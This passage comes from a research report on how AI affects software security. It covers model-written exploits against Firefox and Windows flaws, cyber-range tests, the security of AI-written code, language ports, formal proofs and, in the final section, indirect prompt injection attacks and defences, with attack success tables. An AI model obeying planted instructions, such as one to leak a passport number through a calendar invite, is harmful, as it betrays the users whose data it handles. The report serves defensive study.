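| Few flaws | Many flaws | The original model had reached its limit, and the stock was deeper |
| Many flaws | Many flaws | The first scan covered only a small part of the stock |

The Firefox results rule out only the first row as a description of the code after Opus 4.6 had searched it. Choosing between the other two would require knowing what a second, equally long search with Opus 4.6 would have found. After Mythos Preview's search, all three rows are possible again. A scan of Firefox 150 by GPT-6 Astra or by Google's flaw-finding system Big Sleep would be informative because they come from other companies and may miss different flaws.

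Anthropic's count of candidate flaws can't serve as a repeat scan, because it combines several Claude models, a growing list of projects and an unknown amount of computing. The count rose by about 3,000 between May and September and by nearly 12,000 in the next two months. Better models, more computing and new projects could produce that increase even if the older projects were running out of flaws.

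The age of the flaws AI finds would help show whether the supply is running out. Developers can usually work out when a flaw entered the code, as Rescorla did for his 2005 study. If a new model searches the current release of a heavily scanned program and nearly everything it finds is in code from the past few months, then few old flaws are left and the remaining problem is new code. If it keeps finding flaws from 10 or 20 years ago, many old flaws remain. Anthropic's study of 25 projects found a conflict between two settings that had gone unnoticed for 21 years.

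## Whether fixes arrive before attacks

React2Shell showed that attackers can use a published fix to find the flaw, while the fix protects only the machines where it is installed. Defenders now find thousands of flaws with AI, but this makes people safer only if users install the fixes before attackers exploit the flaws.

### How a fix gives the flaw away

Firefox is open source, so when Mozilla repairs a flaw, the change can appear in public code well before it reaches anyone's browser. *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026), a study from Anthropic, examined 18 of these fixes and found that the median wait for the release was 19 days. The browser then downloads the new version automatically, but the user has to restart it. Until then, an attacker can compare the old code with the new, work out which mistake the change corrects, and write an exploit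 that works on anyone who still has the old version. Microsoft keeps Windows source code private, but attackers can still compare the released programs from before and after an update, which is harder.

Exploiting a known flaw used to take scarce experts weeks of work. In 2017, the WannaCry worm hit Windows machines 59 days after Microsoft published the fix. In a 2020 analysis by Mandiant, an incident-response firm now owned by Google, attackers took a month or more to exploit 16 of 25 known flaws.

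Counting the days between the first working exploit and a user installing the fix is a simple way to see what faster exploits change. The delays below are hypothetical, except for the 43 days, which is a measured median discussed later.

| Fix installed after | Days exposed if the exploit takes 30 days | Days exposed if it takes 1 day |
|---|---|---|
| 3 days | 0 | 2 |
| 14 days | 0 | 13 |
| 43 days | 13 | 42 |
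| Never | No limit | No limit |

The firm that installs fixes after two weeks is no longer safe from this exploit. How quickly an exploit appears hardly matters for a device that nobody updates, but its price does, because a cheaper exploit attracts attackers who wouldn't have bothered before.

There are many such devices. Chauvin notes that some older ones cannot receive updates, that software makers stop supporting old hardware, and that many systems still run abandoned programs. Updates can also break things. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed Windows machines around the world, which gives factories and hospitals reason to be wary of updates. Xiao and colleagues add that industrial and medical equipment often has fixed maintenance dates, or guarantees that it will stay switched on. Old flaws therefore remain useful to attackers. SecPod's *What attackers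 actually exploited* reports that the flaws CISA added to its list of exploited vulnerabilities between April and June 2026 included Microsoft flaws from 2008.

### From a published fix to a working exploit

Xiao and colleagues tested how much of the attacker's work a model can do. For each of the 18 Firefox flaws, they gave six Anthropic models the code change, Mozilla's severity rating, and working copies from before and after the fix. All the flaws were in the part of the browser that runs programs from web pages. The models had no internet access and couldn't see the original bug report. The models first had to crash the old version without crashing the new one, to show they had found the right flaw. They then had to turn the crash into an exploit that read a secret from a file the program should never be able to reach.

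With three attempts per flaw, Claude Opus 4.5 produced a crash for 2 of 18 flaws, Opus 4.8 for 11 and Claude Mythos Preview for 14. The models differed more in writing exploits. Mythos Preview wrote eight, Opus 4.8 two, and Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 one each. Mythos Preview finished its first exploit in just under an hour and all eight in about 12 hours.

The Windows test used 21 flaws in the kernel, the core of the operating system, all more recent than the models' training data. Mythos Preview triggered 18 and turned eight into exploits that gave an ordinary user full control of the machine. The eight exploits cost $15,700 in computing, or about $2,000 each. None of the other models produced such an exploit, although Opus 4.8 came close. Microsoft had judged exploitation "less likely" or "unlikely" for 14 of the 21 flaws, and Mythos Preview triggered 13 of those.

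For comparison, Windows Autopatch, Microsoft's service for updating company computers, typically takes seven days to offer a fix to 90 per cent of a company's machines, and doesn't force a restart until day 11. Xiao and colleagues consider this fast by current standards.

The results are alarming, but each test covers only one step in an attack. The Firefox test ran one component on its own instead of the whole browser, and the Windows flaws help only someone who can already run programs on the machine. A criminal also has to find victims, reach them and avoid detection. Anthropic had switched off the safeguards on its public models, so a paying customer would have found them harder to use this way. The study concludes that a lone operator can exploit a month of patches in an afternoon for a few thousand dollars, but its data don't support this. Mythos Preview failed on 13 of the 21 Windows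 flaws, and its successes cost more than a few thousand dollars.

### Attacks on simulated networks

Britain's AISI tests what a model can do once it is inside a network. It uses cyber ranges, which are practice networks built for attack exercises. In one range, "The Last Ones", the goal is to steal data from a protected company database. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes this as a 32-step attack in nine stages. A second range, "Cooling Tower", simulates a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*.

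In May 2026, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower, which no model had completed before, in three of ten. GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in three of ten attempts, but with so few attempts the difference could easily be luck. Each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens, and AISI thinks a larger budget would probably have improved the results.

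Both networks were small, the model started with access, and nobody was defending them. The lack of defenders matters a great deal in an attack with many steps, because an intruder with a 5 per cent chance of being detected at each of the 32 steps would finish unnoticed only 19 per cent of the time. The results from AISI's harder Zero Energy range don't settle how a model would fare against a capable security team either. The undefended tests may be fairly realistic for a company that has no such team.

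AISI also uses shorter tasks, each testing a single skill, to track growth in the length of tasks that models can complete. It estimates how long each task would take a human expert, then calculates the task length at which a model succeeds 80 per cent of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 that was 16 minutes. In November 2025 AISI estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate of the doubling time was 4.7 months, which means growth of nearly sixfold a year instead of nearly threefold. METR's results for general software tasks imply a similar doubling time of 4.2 months.

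Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat both of AISI's trends, and AISI doesn't know whether they belong to a new, faster one. It can hardly tell from its tests, because the longest task takes an expert 12 hours, only six tasks take eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time. AISI timed real people on just over a third of its tasks and relied on experts' estimates for the rest. It also capped each attempt at 2.5 million tokens to keep models comparable, so the figures understate what a well-funded attacker could do with the models. The upward trend looks solid, since leaving out any one model only moves the 4.7-month doubling time to between 4.1 and 5.0 months. But a sixfold increase in the length of tasks models can complete doesn't mean six times as many break-ins.

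### What attackers have done so far

Chauvin expects AI to close the gap between the flaws rated critical and the far fewer that CISA lists as exploited, about 240 in 2025. SecPod counts 75 additions to CISA's list from April to June 2026, a pace of 300 a year, so there has been some growth but no surge. (The security company Flashpoint attributes only 82 to CISA for the whole first half of the year, in Flashpoint's *Global Threat Intelligence Report*, which is hard to square with SecPod's count.)

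VulnCheck keeps a much longer list. Its *State of Exploitation 2026* (2026) lists 884 newly exploited flaws for 2025, and *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) lists 495 for the first half of 2026, 10 per cent more than in the previous six months. The number of published flaws rose by 45 per cent over the same period. Newly exploited flaws therefore fell to 1.4 per cent of the number published, from a peak of 2.7 per cent in late 2023.

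The figures are mixed on whether attackers are getting faster. The median time from publication to the first evidence of an attack fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 in the first half of 2026. But the share of exploited flaws that attackers were using by the day of publication also fell, from 29 to 23 per cent, its 2024 level. About 200 flaws came under attack within 31 days of publication, a number Garrity describes as steady. The median may have fallen partly because so many new flaws were published. If more of the flaws attackers choose from are recent, the median will fall even if attackers work no faster.

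Mandiant's incident investigators put the mean time to exploit at minus seven days for 2025, meaning that the first attack came on average a week before the patch (Kutscher, 2026, *M-Trends 2026*). In 2018 the mean was 63 days, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. A few very early attacks can pull the mean below zero even when most attacks come after the patch. If attackers use one flaw 97 days before its patch and nine others three days after theirs, the mean is minus seven, although installing each patch within two days would have stopped nine of the ten attacks. The same flaw can also be attacked both before and after its patch. At least two groups used a 2025 flaw in Microsoft's SharePoint software before a fix existed, and three more used it afterwards.

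Meanwhile, users have become slower to fix flaws. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) found that organisations completely fixed 26 per cent of the flaws on CISA's list in 2025, down from 38 per cent the year before, and that the median time to a complete fix rose from 32 days to 43. CyberScoop gives the sample as more than 13,000 organisations. The typical organisation had 50 per cent more of these flaws to deal with than the year before. *Security Stagflation*, by the non-profit Center for Internet Security, compares this to an economy where prices rise and output stands still.

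Exploited flaws were also the most common way into the organisations Verizon studied, at 31 per cent of breaches, ahead of stolen passwords at 13 per cent. CPO Magazine's *Verizon 2026 DBIR* reports that Verizon's researchers blame the patching shortfall more than AI. Verizon's data end in November 2025, before Mythos Preview was available outside Anthropic, so they don't cover the newest models' effect on attacks.

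Confirmed cases of attackers using AI are still modest. In May 2026 Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* announced the first zero-day exploit that Google believes an attacker developed with AI. The exploit bypassed the second login step in a widely used administration tool, and a criminal group planned to use it on a large scale. SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026) adds that the group's errors probably interfered with the plan, and that a patch is now available. Larsen (2026), in *Adversaries Are Industrializing AI Across the Attack Lifecycle*, also lists suspected Russia-linked groups among the attackers using AI. Kutscher describes malware that queries a language model during an attack, but doesn't consider 2025 the year when breaches were "the direct result of AI". In Verizon's data, the median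 attacker had used or researched AI help for 15 known techniques. Less than 2.5 per cent of the AI-assisted malware did anything unusual.

Garrity concludes that the danger from AI has been overhyped so far. One of his reasons is that attackers had exploited only 14 of 1,061 flaws found with AI, or 1.3 per cent, about the same rate as for all flaws. That is reassuring about publishing such flaws, but it doesn't measure attackers' own use of AI, because the flaws were counted by how they were found, regardless of how the exploits were built.

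Mythos Preview could exploit 16 of the 39 flaws in Anthropic's two tests, while real attackers exploit only one or two flaws in a hundred. Attackers may not have had models that good, or not without safeguards, in which case exploitation should rise as similar models spread. Or they may already have had more usable flaws than profitable victims, in which case better models will change less. Chauvin holds the first view. Figures that end in June 2026 are not enough to tell which explanation is right, particularly because evidence of an attack often turns up months later.

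### Organisations that fall behind

The second possibility should give little reassurance to a firm that attackers used to ignore. In *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, Benjamin Murphy and Twm Stone divide companies into a leading edge of firms such as Google, which can quickly turn new research into better defences, and a much larger trailing edge with old software and few security staff. They cite a British government survey in which only 32 per cent of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks, and 40 per cent used two-factor authentication.

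Neglect of this sort has been a fairly sensible gamble, because the people skilled enough to carry out attacks are scarce and go where the money is. If breaking into a small firm costs a criminal $10,000 in labour and brings in $4,000 on average, it isn't worth doing. If AI cuts the cost to $1,000, the same firm becomes worth attacking without having changed anything. Murphy and Stone expect exploits to arrive sooner as well, so a trailing firm that catches up with the best practice of 2025 will still be too slow. They think most such firms will spend more only after an attack has hurt them. Part of the damage also falls on customers whose data is leaked, and the firm rarely pays for that.

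A small firm may not need to be good at security if its suppliers are. When a provider repairs a hosted email service, every customer gets the repair at once, including those who have never heard of the flaw. Browsers and phones update themselves. Mozilla has moved its small Firefox releases from monthly to roughly weekly, and Microsoft can install some Windows fixes without a restart. Governments are also pushing for faster fixes. In June, CISA (2026) ordered US federal agencies to fix the most dangerous flaws first and let minor ones wait. The shortest deadline is three days (HSToday, *CISA Issues New Directive*). FedRAMP (2026), the programme that approves cloud services for those agencies, is making matching rules compulsory by 7 December, which may well benefit the services' private customers too.

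Murphy and Stone accept that some protection reaches firms this way, but they point out that firms also run in-house software and unusual set-ups that no supplier maintains. Suppliers also bring risks. Outside companies were involved in 48 per cent of the breaches in Verizon's data, and in 55 per cent of those at small and medium-sized businesses. These figures partly reflect how much firms now rely on outside companies, so they don't show that firms would be safer without them. But moving to a hosted service still leaves security work to do. In the cloud accounts of outside companies that Verizon examined, it took almost eight months to resolve half of the weak passwords and badly set permissions, and automatic updates don't correct these problems.

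The reply is strongest for a business that runs on ordinary laptops, a browser and hosted email. Its patching work falls, provided it lets updates install and keeps its accounts secure. The work moves to suppliers, who have to test and release fixes faster than before, but one supplier's team can do what thousands of customers used to do separately. A company with its own servers and custom programs gets much less of this help. Its security work rises, because a 43-day patching delay that was a minor problem when exploits took a month is dangerous when they take a day. Hospitals and factories with machines that can't take updates are worse off still, because faster fixes don't help them. They have to cut those machines off from the rest of the network or replace them.

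## Whether AI-written software adds flaws or removes them

Repairing old flaws doesn't reduce the total if new code adds flaws at the same rate. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, the advantage shifts towards defence only if $N$, the number of flaws, grows more slowly than the search for them. AI can raise $N$ by writing large amounts of new code, or lower it by translating old code into safer languages and helping to prove programs correct.

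The number of flaws that new code adds is its length multiplied by its flaw density, the number of flaws per thousand lines. The hypothetical team from the pessimists' case, which triples its output while halving its flaw density, adds 1.5 times as many flaws as before. The team would have to cut its flaw density by two-thirds to add no more flaws than before.

### Security tests for AI-written code

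Most tests of AI-written code give a model an ordinary programming task with a security risk that the instructions don't mention. For example, a program that imports documents can open normal archives correctly but still let a malicious archive write files outside the intended folder. One set of hidden tests checks whether the code works, and another checks whether attacks on it succeed.

*BaxBench* (Vero et al., 2025) tested whether models could write complete web back-ends, the part of a site that runs on the server. The best model, OpenAI's o1, wrote correct programs 62 per cent of the time. On average, attacks succeeded against about half of each model's correct programs. *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used 186 feature requests from real open-source projects. An agent running Claude 4 Sonnet produced working code for 57 per cent of them, but only 11.8 per cent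 of its solutions were secure. Hints about the likely vulnerability didn't solve the problem.

Those are older models, and newer ones do better. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues, 2026) is the widest independent comparison. It covers 32 models from seven families, with three successive releases per family. Each model wrote 100 solutions to each of 119 small tasks. In every family, the newest release wrote code that was both working and secure more often than the first did. But a gap remained in every family between working code and secure code, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's was still wide. Some of the newest proprietary models also made memory and integer mistakes that their predecessors had avoided.

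For larger tasks, the longest series of comparable scores comes from Endor Labs, a company that makes security tools for coding agents. Its *AI Coding Agent Security Benchmark* extends Zhao and colleagues' test to 200 tasks, and *Fable 5.1 takes the top spot* (Compagna, 2026) adds the latest models. All the models below ran in the same program, Claude Code. The last column is calculated from the other two.

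| Model | Code works | Code works and is secure | Share of working code that is insecure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 45.3% | 6.1% | 87% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 68.7% | 8.4% | 88% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.2% | 10.6% | 86% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.5% | 16.8% | 78% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 73.7% | 14.5% | 80% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 60.3% | 19.6% | 67% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 73.7% | 32.4% | 56% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 87.2% | 37.4% | 57% |

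Up to Opus 4.6, the secure score rose only because more of the code worked, while the insecure share of working code hardly changed. That share has since fallen by about a third, although Fable 5.1 is no better than Opus 5 by this measure.

The scores are somewhat noisy. Endor Labs doesn't count solutions that a model remembered from the published fix, and identifying them takes judgement. Without that correction, Opus 5 would be ahead of Fable 5.1. In *Recall, not reasoning*, a post about cheating on the test, Endor Labs also describes a solution that its scoring wrongly passed as secure, and says it plans to move to a strengthened set of tasks. A difference of two or three points between models means little, but the rise from 6 to 37 per cent is too large for such errors to explain.

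*Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026), a newer and harder test, started from 150 real vulnerabilities and removed the code around each one. An agent then had to rewrite a single function, a whole file or a large part of the program. The six agents produced working code for between 73.6 and 91.3 per cent of the tasks. The best, Claude Fable 5, produced code that was also secure for 25.1 per cent. Giving an agent more to write made it less likely to finish a working program but no less likely to make it secure. Several of the researchers work for Alibaba's Qwen team, whose model helped write the tests and also took part, but it finished in the middle of the rankings.

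Another vendor reports the most pessimistic trend. Veracode's *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* (2026) gives an average security pass rate of 56 per cent across all models, compared with 55 per cent in its first report. The top score hasn't moved much either. GPT-5.5 led with 68 per cent, while Digitalisation World's *Why LLMs are plateauing*, by a Veracode executive, puts OpenAI's earlier GPT-5 reasoning models at 70 per cent or more. The average alone could hide improvement in the best models, since it covers more than 100 models and six of the 11 added this year scored between 50 and 53 per cent. Timing may explain part of the disagreement with Endor Labs, which found the largest gains in models newer than GPT-5.5.

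Veracode and the academics agree more about which flaws models keep producing. In Veracode's tests, models avoided SQL injection 83 per cent of the time but log injection only 12 per cent. Log injection lets an attacker forge entries in a program's records. Santos de Moura and colleagues also found it in the code of most models.

### What the scores leave out

These low scores don't measure how common flaws are in AI-written code generally. Zhao and colleagues chose tasks for which human programmers had committed vulnerable code, and Wu and colleagues also started from known vulnerabilities, so the original human code would score zero on security. We can't tell from these tests whether an AI that gets 37 per cent of such tasks right is better or worse than people at ordinary programming.

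They are more useful for comparing models. If ordinary code improved as much as the code Endor Labs tested, where the insecure share fell from 87 to 57 per cent, flaw density would drop by about a third. A team that increased its code output by more than 53 per cent would still add more flaws than before.

Developers can also lower the density of flaws without waiting for a more capable model. *SecPI* (2026) describes fine-tuning existing models on about 1,300 worked examples of reasoning about security. The tuned models wrote secure code more often, even when nobody asked for it. Merely telling models to be careful about security reduced the share of correct answers on ordinary programming problems by 4.1 per cent for o4-mini and 6.2 per cent for o3.

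Security also depends on the software surrounding the AI-written code. In *The Security Decisions Claude Code and Codex Make*, Ong and Vikati (2026) had two agents build the same web application and ran 33 attacks against the results. The scores mostly reflected the web framework, the ready-made code each application was built on. A framework with safe defaults protects against careless coding by either a model or a person. The study covered only 12 sessions, but Santos de Moura and colleagues similarly recommend giving the model secure components to build with.

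### More code, and flaws in the agents themselves

Nobody in this debate has a good figure for how much faster code is growing. Veracode reports that AI writes about half of the code that developers commit at organisations using AI coding tools, but that share doesn't show how much total output has grown. Output has doubled if people still write as much as before, but it hasn't changed if AI has only replaced code they used to type.

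*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how one engineer supervising AI agents added just over a million lines to a widely used program in 11 days. This was a translation of existing code, which is easier than writing that many lines of new features. Releases are also becoming more frequent. Help Net Security reports that of 53 AI agent projects tracked by the security organisation OWASP, seven publish updates at least daily, and one averaged a release every eight hours. At that pace, a person can't check each version before installing it.

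Agent software has flaws of its own. OWASP's 2026 review counted 22 security advisories (public notices of vulnerabilities) for Claude Code, 15 for AutoGPT and 57 for n8n, a tool for automating office workflows. One flaw in the coding tool Cursor shows how an ordinary safeguard, a list of approved commands, can fail around an agent. Cursor let its agent run certain harmless commands without asking the user. An attacker who tampered with the environment in which the commands ran could make an approved command run hostile code, still without the user being asked.

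The counts don't show that n8n is less secure than AutoGPT. A popular tool attracts more researchers, and a company that publishes every flaw will have more advisories than one that fixes them quietly. A project with no advisories may have few flaws, or nobody may have looked. Suppose outsiders find half of one tool's 100 flaws and a tenth of another's 200. The first tool gets 50 advisories and the second gets 20. To compare n8n and AutoGPT fairly, someone would have to search both with equal effort.

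### Moving old code to a safer language

AI can also remove thousands of flaws without finding each one, by rewriting programs in a safer language. Many serious vulnerabilities are memory errors, in which a program writes past the end of its allotted space or keeps using memory after freeing it. Languages such as C and Zig leave it largely to the programmer to prevent these errors. Rust's compiler rejects ordinary code that uses memory after freeing it, and the finished program stops if it tries to read or write outside a list.

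The obstacle was always the cost of rewriting the code. Bun, a program that runs JavaScript, had 535,496 lines of Zig and a long record of memory bugs. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, estimates that rewriting it by hand would have taken three engineers about a year. He did it in May 2026 with an early version of Claude Fable 5, spending about $165,000 on computing. Anthropic owns Bun and employs Sumner, so he isn't neutral.

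The method matters as much as the model. Claude first wrote a guide for turning Zig patterns into Rust. Then, for each file, one copy of Claude translated the code and two others, which saw only the resulting changes, looked for mistakes. Up to 64 copies worked at once. Bun's tests make more than a million checks and are written in TypeScript, so the same tests could run on both the Zig and Rust versions. When they all passed, Sumner merged the new code. Willison (2026) later found the names of 563 Rust files inside his copy of Claude Code, which supports Sumner's claim that the new version is in real use.

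Sumner counts 128 bugs that the rewrite fixed and 19 known ones that it introduced, all since repaired. Few of these need be vulnerabilities, since the 128 include badly coloured help text. One of the 19 shows the benefit of Rust very well. The translation carried over an old counting error and, by setting a limit too low, made it possible to trigger. Rust stopped the program instead of letting it write past the end of a list. A crash is annoying, but an attacker can do much less with it than with a stray write. (Zig would have stopped too with its safety checks on, but Bun used those only on Windows.)

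Rust's guarantee of memory safety doesn't cover all of Bun. About 4 per cent of Bun's Rust code sits in blocks marked "unsafe", where the programmer is responsible for memory safety, mostly to call libraries in C or C++. The engine that runs the JavaScript is still C++. During the port, Claude wrote code that handed a piece of memory to an outside library and then freed it while the library still needed it. The compiler accepted this, but an AI reviewer caught it. Rust also doesn't prevent flaws unrelated to memory, such as a missing password check.

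Kelley (2026), in *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite*, doubts that the language deserves the credit, though as the creator of Zig he also has a stake in this. He argues that bugs go away when people put in the time to find them, and that Bun's team hadn't. He also questions whether the tests can be trusted to catch errors in a million lines that no person had reviewed, when the same tests had missed so many bugs in the old code. The second objection is strong. Sumner read much of the new code himself, but no one can read a million lines closely in 11 days.

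Sumner's account doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the new language and how much from the security work that followed. Since the port, Bun has had 11 rounds of AI security review and constant automated testing of the code that reads files. The same work on the Zig version would have produced some of the improvement. But review and testing have to continue for as long as people change the code, while the new language's compiler checks every later change without extra work.

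The port also shows why flaws per thousand lines can be a misleading measure. Bun now has about 780,000 lines of Rust, roughly 46 per cent more than it had in Zig, although comments and later additions may account for part of the increase. If the number of flaws had stayed the same, the density would have fallen by 31 per cent without making anyone safer.

### Machine-checked proofs

Formal verification goes further than a safer language. Someone writes a specification, a precise statement of what the program must do, and then a proof that the program does it for every possible input. A proof checker accepts the proof only if each step follows from the ones before.

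A proof can be very hard to find, but it is easy to check. If an AI makes 1,000 bad attempts, a proof checker will reject them all. Defenders therefore get a quick and reliable way to tell that a proposed defence works, which they lack in most security research. They also don't have to trust the AI that wrote the proof or understand how it got there.

AI has greatly reduced the human work needed to write proofs. A blog post by the security writer xm4ch1n3 describes lf-lean, a project in which the company Theorem translated all 1,276 statements of a textbook on program proofs from one proof language to another and proved that the translations matched the originals. This took about two days of human work, compared with an estimated 2.75 years by hand. However, the textbook's statements were already worked out, while most companies have never written down exactly what their software should do.

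The same post describes a test of lean-zip, a compression program with a proof of correctness, which is closer to everyday software. Someone gave a Claude agent standard testing tools and had it attack lean-zip over a weekend, in 105 million runs. The agent found no flaws in the proven code. It did find a way to make the archive reader stop working, but nobody had verified that part. More seriously, it found a memory error in the runtime, the C++ code that every program in the Lean language depends on, and a 156-byte file could trigger it. The blogger reports this second-hand and hadn't read the code.

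In that result, proof seems to have removed the flaws it covered, and the remaining flaws were in parts of the system that the proof assumed worked. Every proof makes some assumptions of this kind about the runtime, the compiler, the processor and the proof checker. Defenders can focus their search on these parts, and fixing a shared runtime helps every program that uses it.

A wrong specification is harder to deal with, because the checker will accept a proof that the program meets it. Home Assistant, a program for controlling household devices, once let anyone on the network read its error log, which could contain sensitive data, without logging in. A proof that the program returned the log correctly would still have been valid, because nobody had specified who was allowed to read it. Wu and colleagues found that AI agents almost never avoid weaknesses that depend on an unstated rule like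 this one. Even with verification, a person still has to decide on the rule and add it to the specification.

Proving code correct doesn't prevent every attack. An attacker can still log in with a password that was stolen or that an employee gave away, and an administrator can give a program far more access than it needs.

### Programs that nobody maintains

Bun has a paid team, and someone who commissions a proof usually plans to keep the program. Much AI-written software has neither advantage. An employee who asks an AI for a tool to sort invoices may use it for years without knowing it has a flaw, and no supplier will send an update. Schneier expects a lot of such "instant software" to stay on networks for a long time. He also describes older software and connected devices that have no security team, and a forgotten invoice tool is in much the same position.

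Schneier's essay also gives a reason why more flaws needn't mean more break-ins. He observes that attackers spread the effort of finding a flaw over many victims, and that custom programs make this harder because they all differ. If 1,000 offices use the same commercial product with one flaw, an attacker who finds it can try it on all 1,000. If each office instead has its own AI-written tool with three flaws, there are 3,000 flaws, but each one exposes only one office.

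This protection is weaker than it looks if the tools come from the same few models. A model that fails to guard against log injection in one office's tool will probably fail to do so in the next, and an attacker can test for the mistake without seeing the code. AI that is cheap to run would also make it worthwhile for attackers to study a single office. For now, attackers' lack of access to the code probably protects these programs more than their variety does, though a tool that faces the open internet has less of that protection.

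Schneier is more hopeful about future software. If AI can find flaws, developers can use it to check new code before release and to train models that write better code. He thinks new software could eventually have no easily findable vulnerabilities. The recent scores from Endor Labs suggest progress toward that goal, but a model that leaves a flaw in more than half of its working solutions to hard tasks hasn't reached it.

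### How to measure the net effect

To measure the effect directly, researchers would take a random sample of programs in use, including small internal ones, and compare releases from before and after their developers adopted AI tools. They would search every release with the same model and the same amount of computing, since a better search of newer code would make it look worse. For each confirmed flaw, they would record when it entered the code, whether a person or an AI wrote it, and when it disappeared.

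The net change in flaws depends on both how many are added and how many are removed. A hypothetical program has 100 flaws in 2023. By 2026, AI tools have removed 70 of them, but new code has added 90, so the program has 120. Counting only the repairs would miss this increase of 20, and counting only the new flaws would greatly overstate it.

Flaw totals should be per program or per feature, since AI can change the number of lines without changing what the software does. They should also account for severity and the number of installed copies, because a flaw in Bun reaches far more people than one in an invoice tool. The search for flaws should include a model from a different company and some human experts, in case a model overlooks the kinds of mistakes it tends to make.

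Even a careful comparison over time would mix the effect of AI with the effects of everything else that changed, and teams that adopt AI early may be more ambitious or careless than others. A trial could address both problems by randomly assigning the same feature requests to developers with and without AI tools, letting each group use its normal review process, and giving the finished code to testers who don't know which group wrote it. It would also need to record how many features each group finished, because fewer flaws per feature can still mean more flaws in total.

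## Whether more capable models are harder to hijack

Attackers can hijack an agent by planting instructions in an email it reads, and safer programming languages and proofs don't prevent this. Protection against this attack, called indirect prompt injection, depends largely on how reliably the model ignores the planted instructions. If models get better at ignoring them as they become more capable, much of the work of securing agents will disappear. Otherwise, developers will have to work separately for each improvement in resistance.

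Early evidence was discouraging. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) describes a contest to find tasks on which language models do worse as they grow. One winning entry told models to repeat or capitalise sentences without following any instructions in them, then gave them a sentence containing a command. The smallest models couldn't do the task at all. Results improved up to about $10^{21}$ arithmetic operations of training, then got worse in every series of models, apparently because the larger ones began to follow the planted command.

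That test measured how much probability a model assigned to the correct continuation, so a model could score worse just by becoming more confident in a mistake it already made. The models also had no tools and no private data to leak. But the result showed that making a model more capable doesn't automatically make it safer.

### Two effects of capability

Suppose an attacker plants an instruction for an agent to find the user's passport number and put it in a calendar invitation to an outside address. The agent has to find the number among other messages, copy it correctly and call the calendar tool in the right format. A weak model may fail at any of these steps, while a model that gets better at following instructions also gets better at following the attacker's. In Google DeepMind's tests of Gemini, Shi and colleagues found that password-reset codes, which averaged 65 characters, were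 harder to steal than passport numbers of ten or fewer characters. They warn against mistaking this kind of failure for security.

A more capable model that is asked to summarise email may detect that a command planted in a message, such as one to send a passport number to a stranger, has nothing to do with the task. But developers also train models to give planted commands less weight, so the effect of capability is hard to separate from the effect of that training.

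### The same models before and after training

Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-SecAlign*, compared three of Meta's Llama models before giving them any special training against planted instructions. The most capable model had the highest attack success rate (the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's aim) on every benchmark. The models may also differ in ways other than capability, and the researchers couldn't afford to isolate its effect by training models of several sizes with the same recipe.

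Their results for two Qwen models fit the same pattern. On AgentDojo, a test in which agents use simulated banking, travel and office tools, the 27-billion-parameter model completed 90 per cent of ordinary tasks, and 27 per cent of attacks on it succeeded. The 4-billion-parameter model completed 43 per cent of the tasks, and 3 per cent of attacks on it succeeded.

Chen and colleagues then trained the models on about 19,000 ordinary requests that each came with a piece of text, such as a request for a recipe, accompanied by the name of a dish. They inserted an unrelated instruction into each text and trained the models to prefer answering the real request over the planted one. The attack success rate on AgentDojo fell to 2.2 per cent for the larger Qwen model and 0.7 per cent for the smaller one. All three Llamas also became harder to hijack.

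An older version of this training, SecAlign, shows how a model can look secure because it has become much less useful. SecAlign always put the planted instruction at the end of the text, so the model learned to ignore whatever came last, including the user's request. No AgentDojo attack succeeded against the largest Llama trained this way, but it completed only 6 per cent of its tasks, down from 60 per cent. Chen and colleagues avoided the problem by varying where the planted instruction appeared and training on the model's own answers.

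The attacks in these tests were all written in advance. In an adaptive attack, the attacker targets a particular defence and revises the attack when it fails. Chen and colleagues tried one that uses a model's internal calculations to search for a string of characters that makes the model obey the attacker. It succeeded 47 per cent of the time against the trained 70-billion-parameter Llama and 21 per cent against the trained 8-billion-parameter version, down from 98 and 87 per cent. The stronger model was therefore still easier to hijack after much the same training, at least for an attacker with a copy of its weights.

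Other defences have similar trouble. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr et al., 2025) tested twelve of them with adaptive attacks. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin et al., 2026) cites that work as evidence that adaptive attacks easily get past defences that had reported an attack success rate of zero. Chen et al. say their own models remain vulnerable to these attacks.

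### What Google learned from Gemini

Gemini 2.5 was more capable than Gemini 2.0, and Google had also trained it on thousands of automatically generated attacks paired with safe responses. Shi and colleagues ran three adaptive attacks on both models, each designed to steal a passport number. Two of the attacks, TAP and Actor-Critic, use planted text written in ordinary language, and the third, Beam Search, uses random-looking tokens.

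| Attack | Tool the attacker misuses | Success against Gemini 2.0 | Success against Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAP | Email | 99.8% | 53.6% |
| TAP | Calendar | 100% | 94.6% |
| Actor-Critic | Email | 66.2% | 40.8% |
| Actor-Critic | Calendar | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Beam Search | Email | 74.8% | 4.2% |
| Beam Search | Calendar | 98.6% | 0% |

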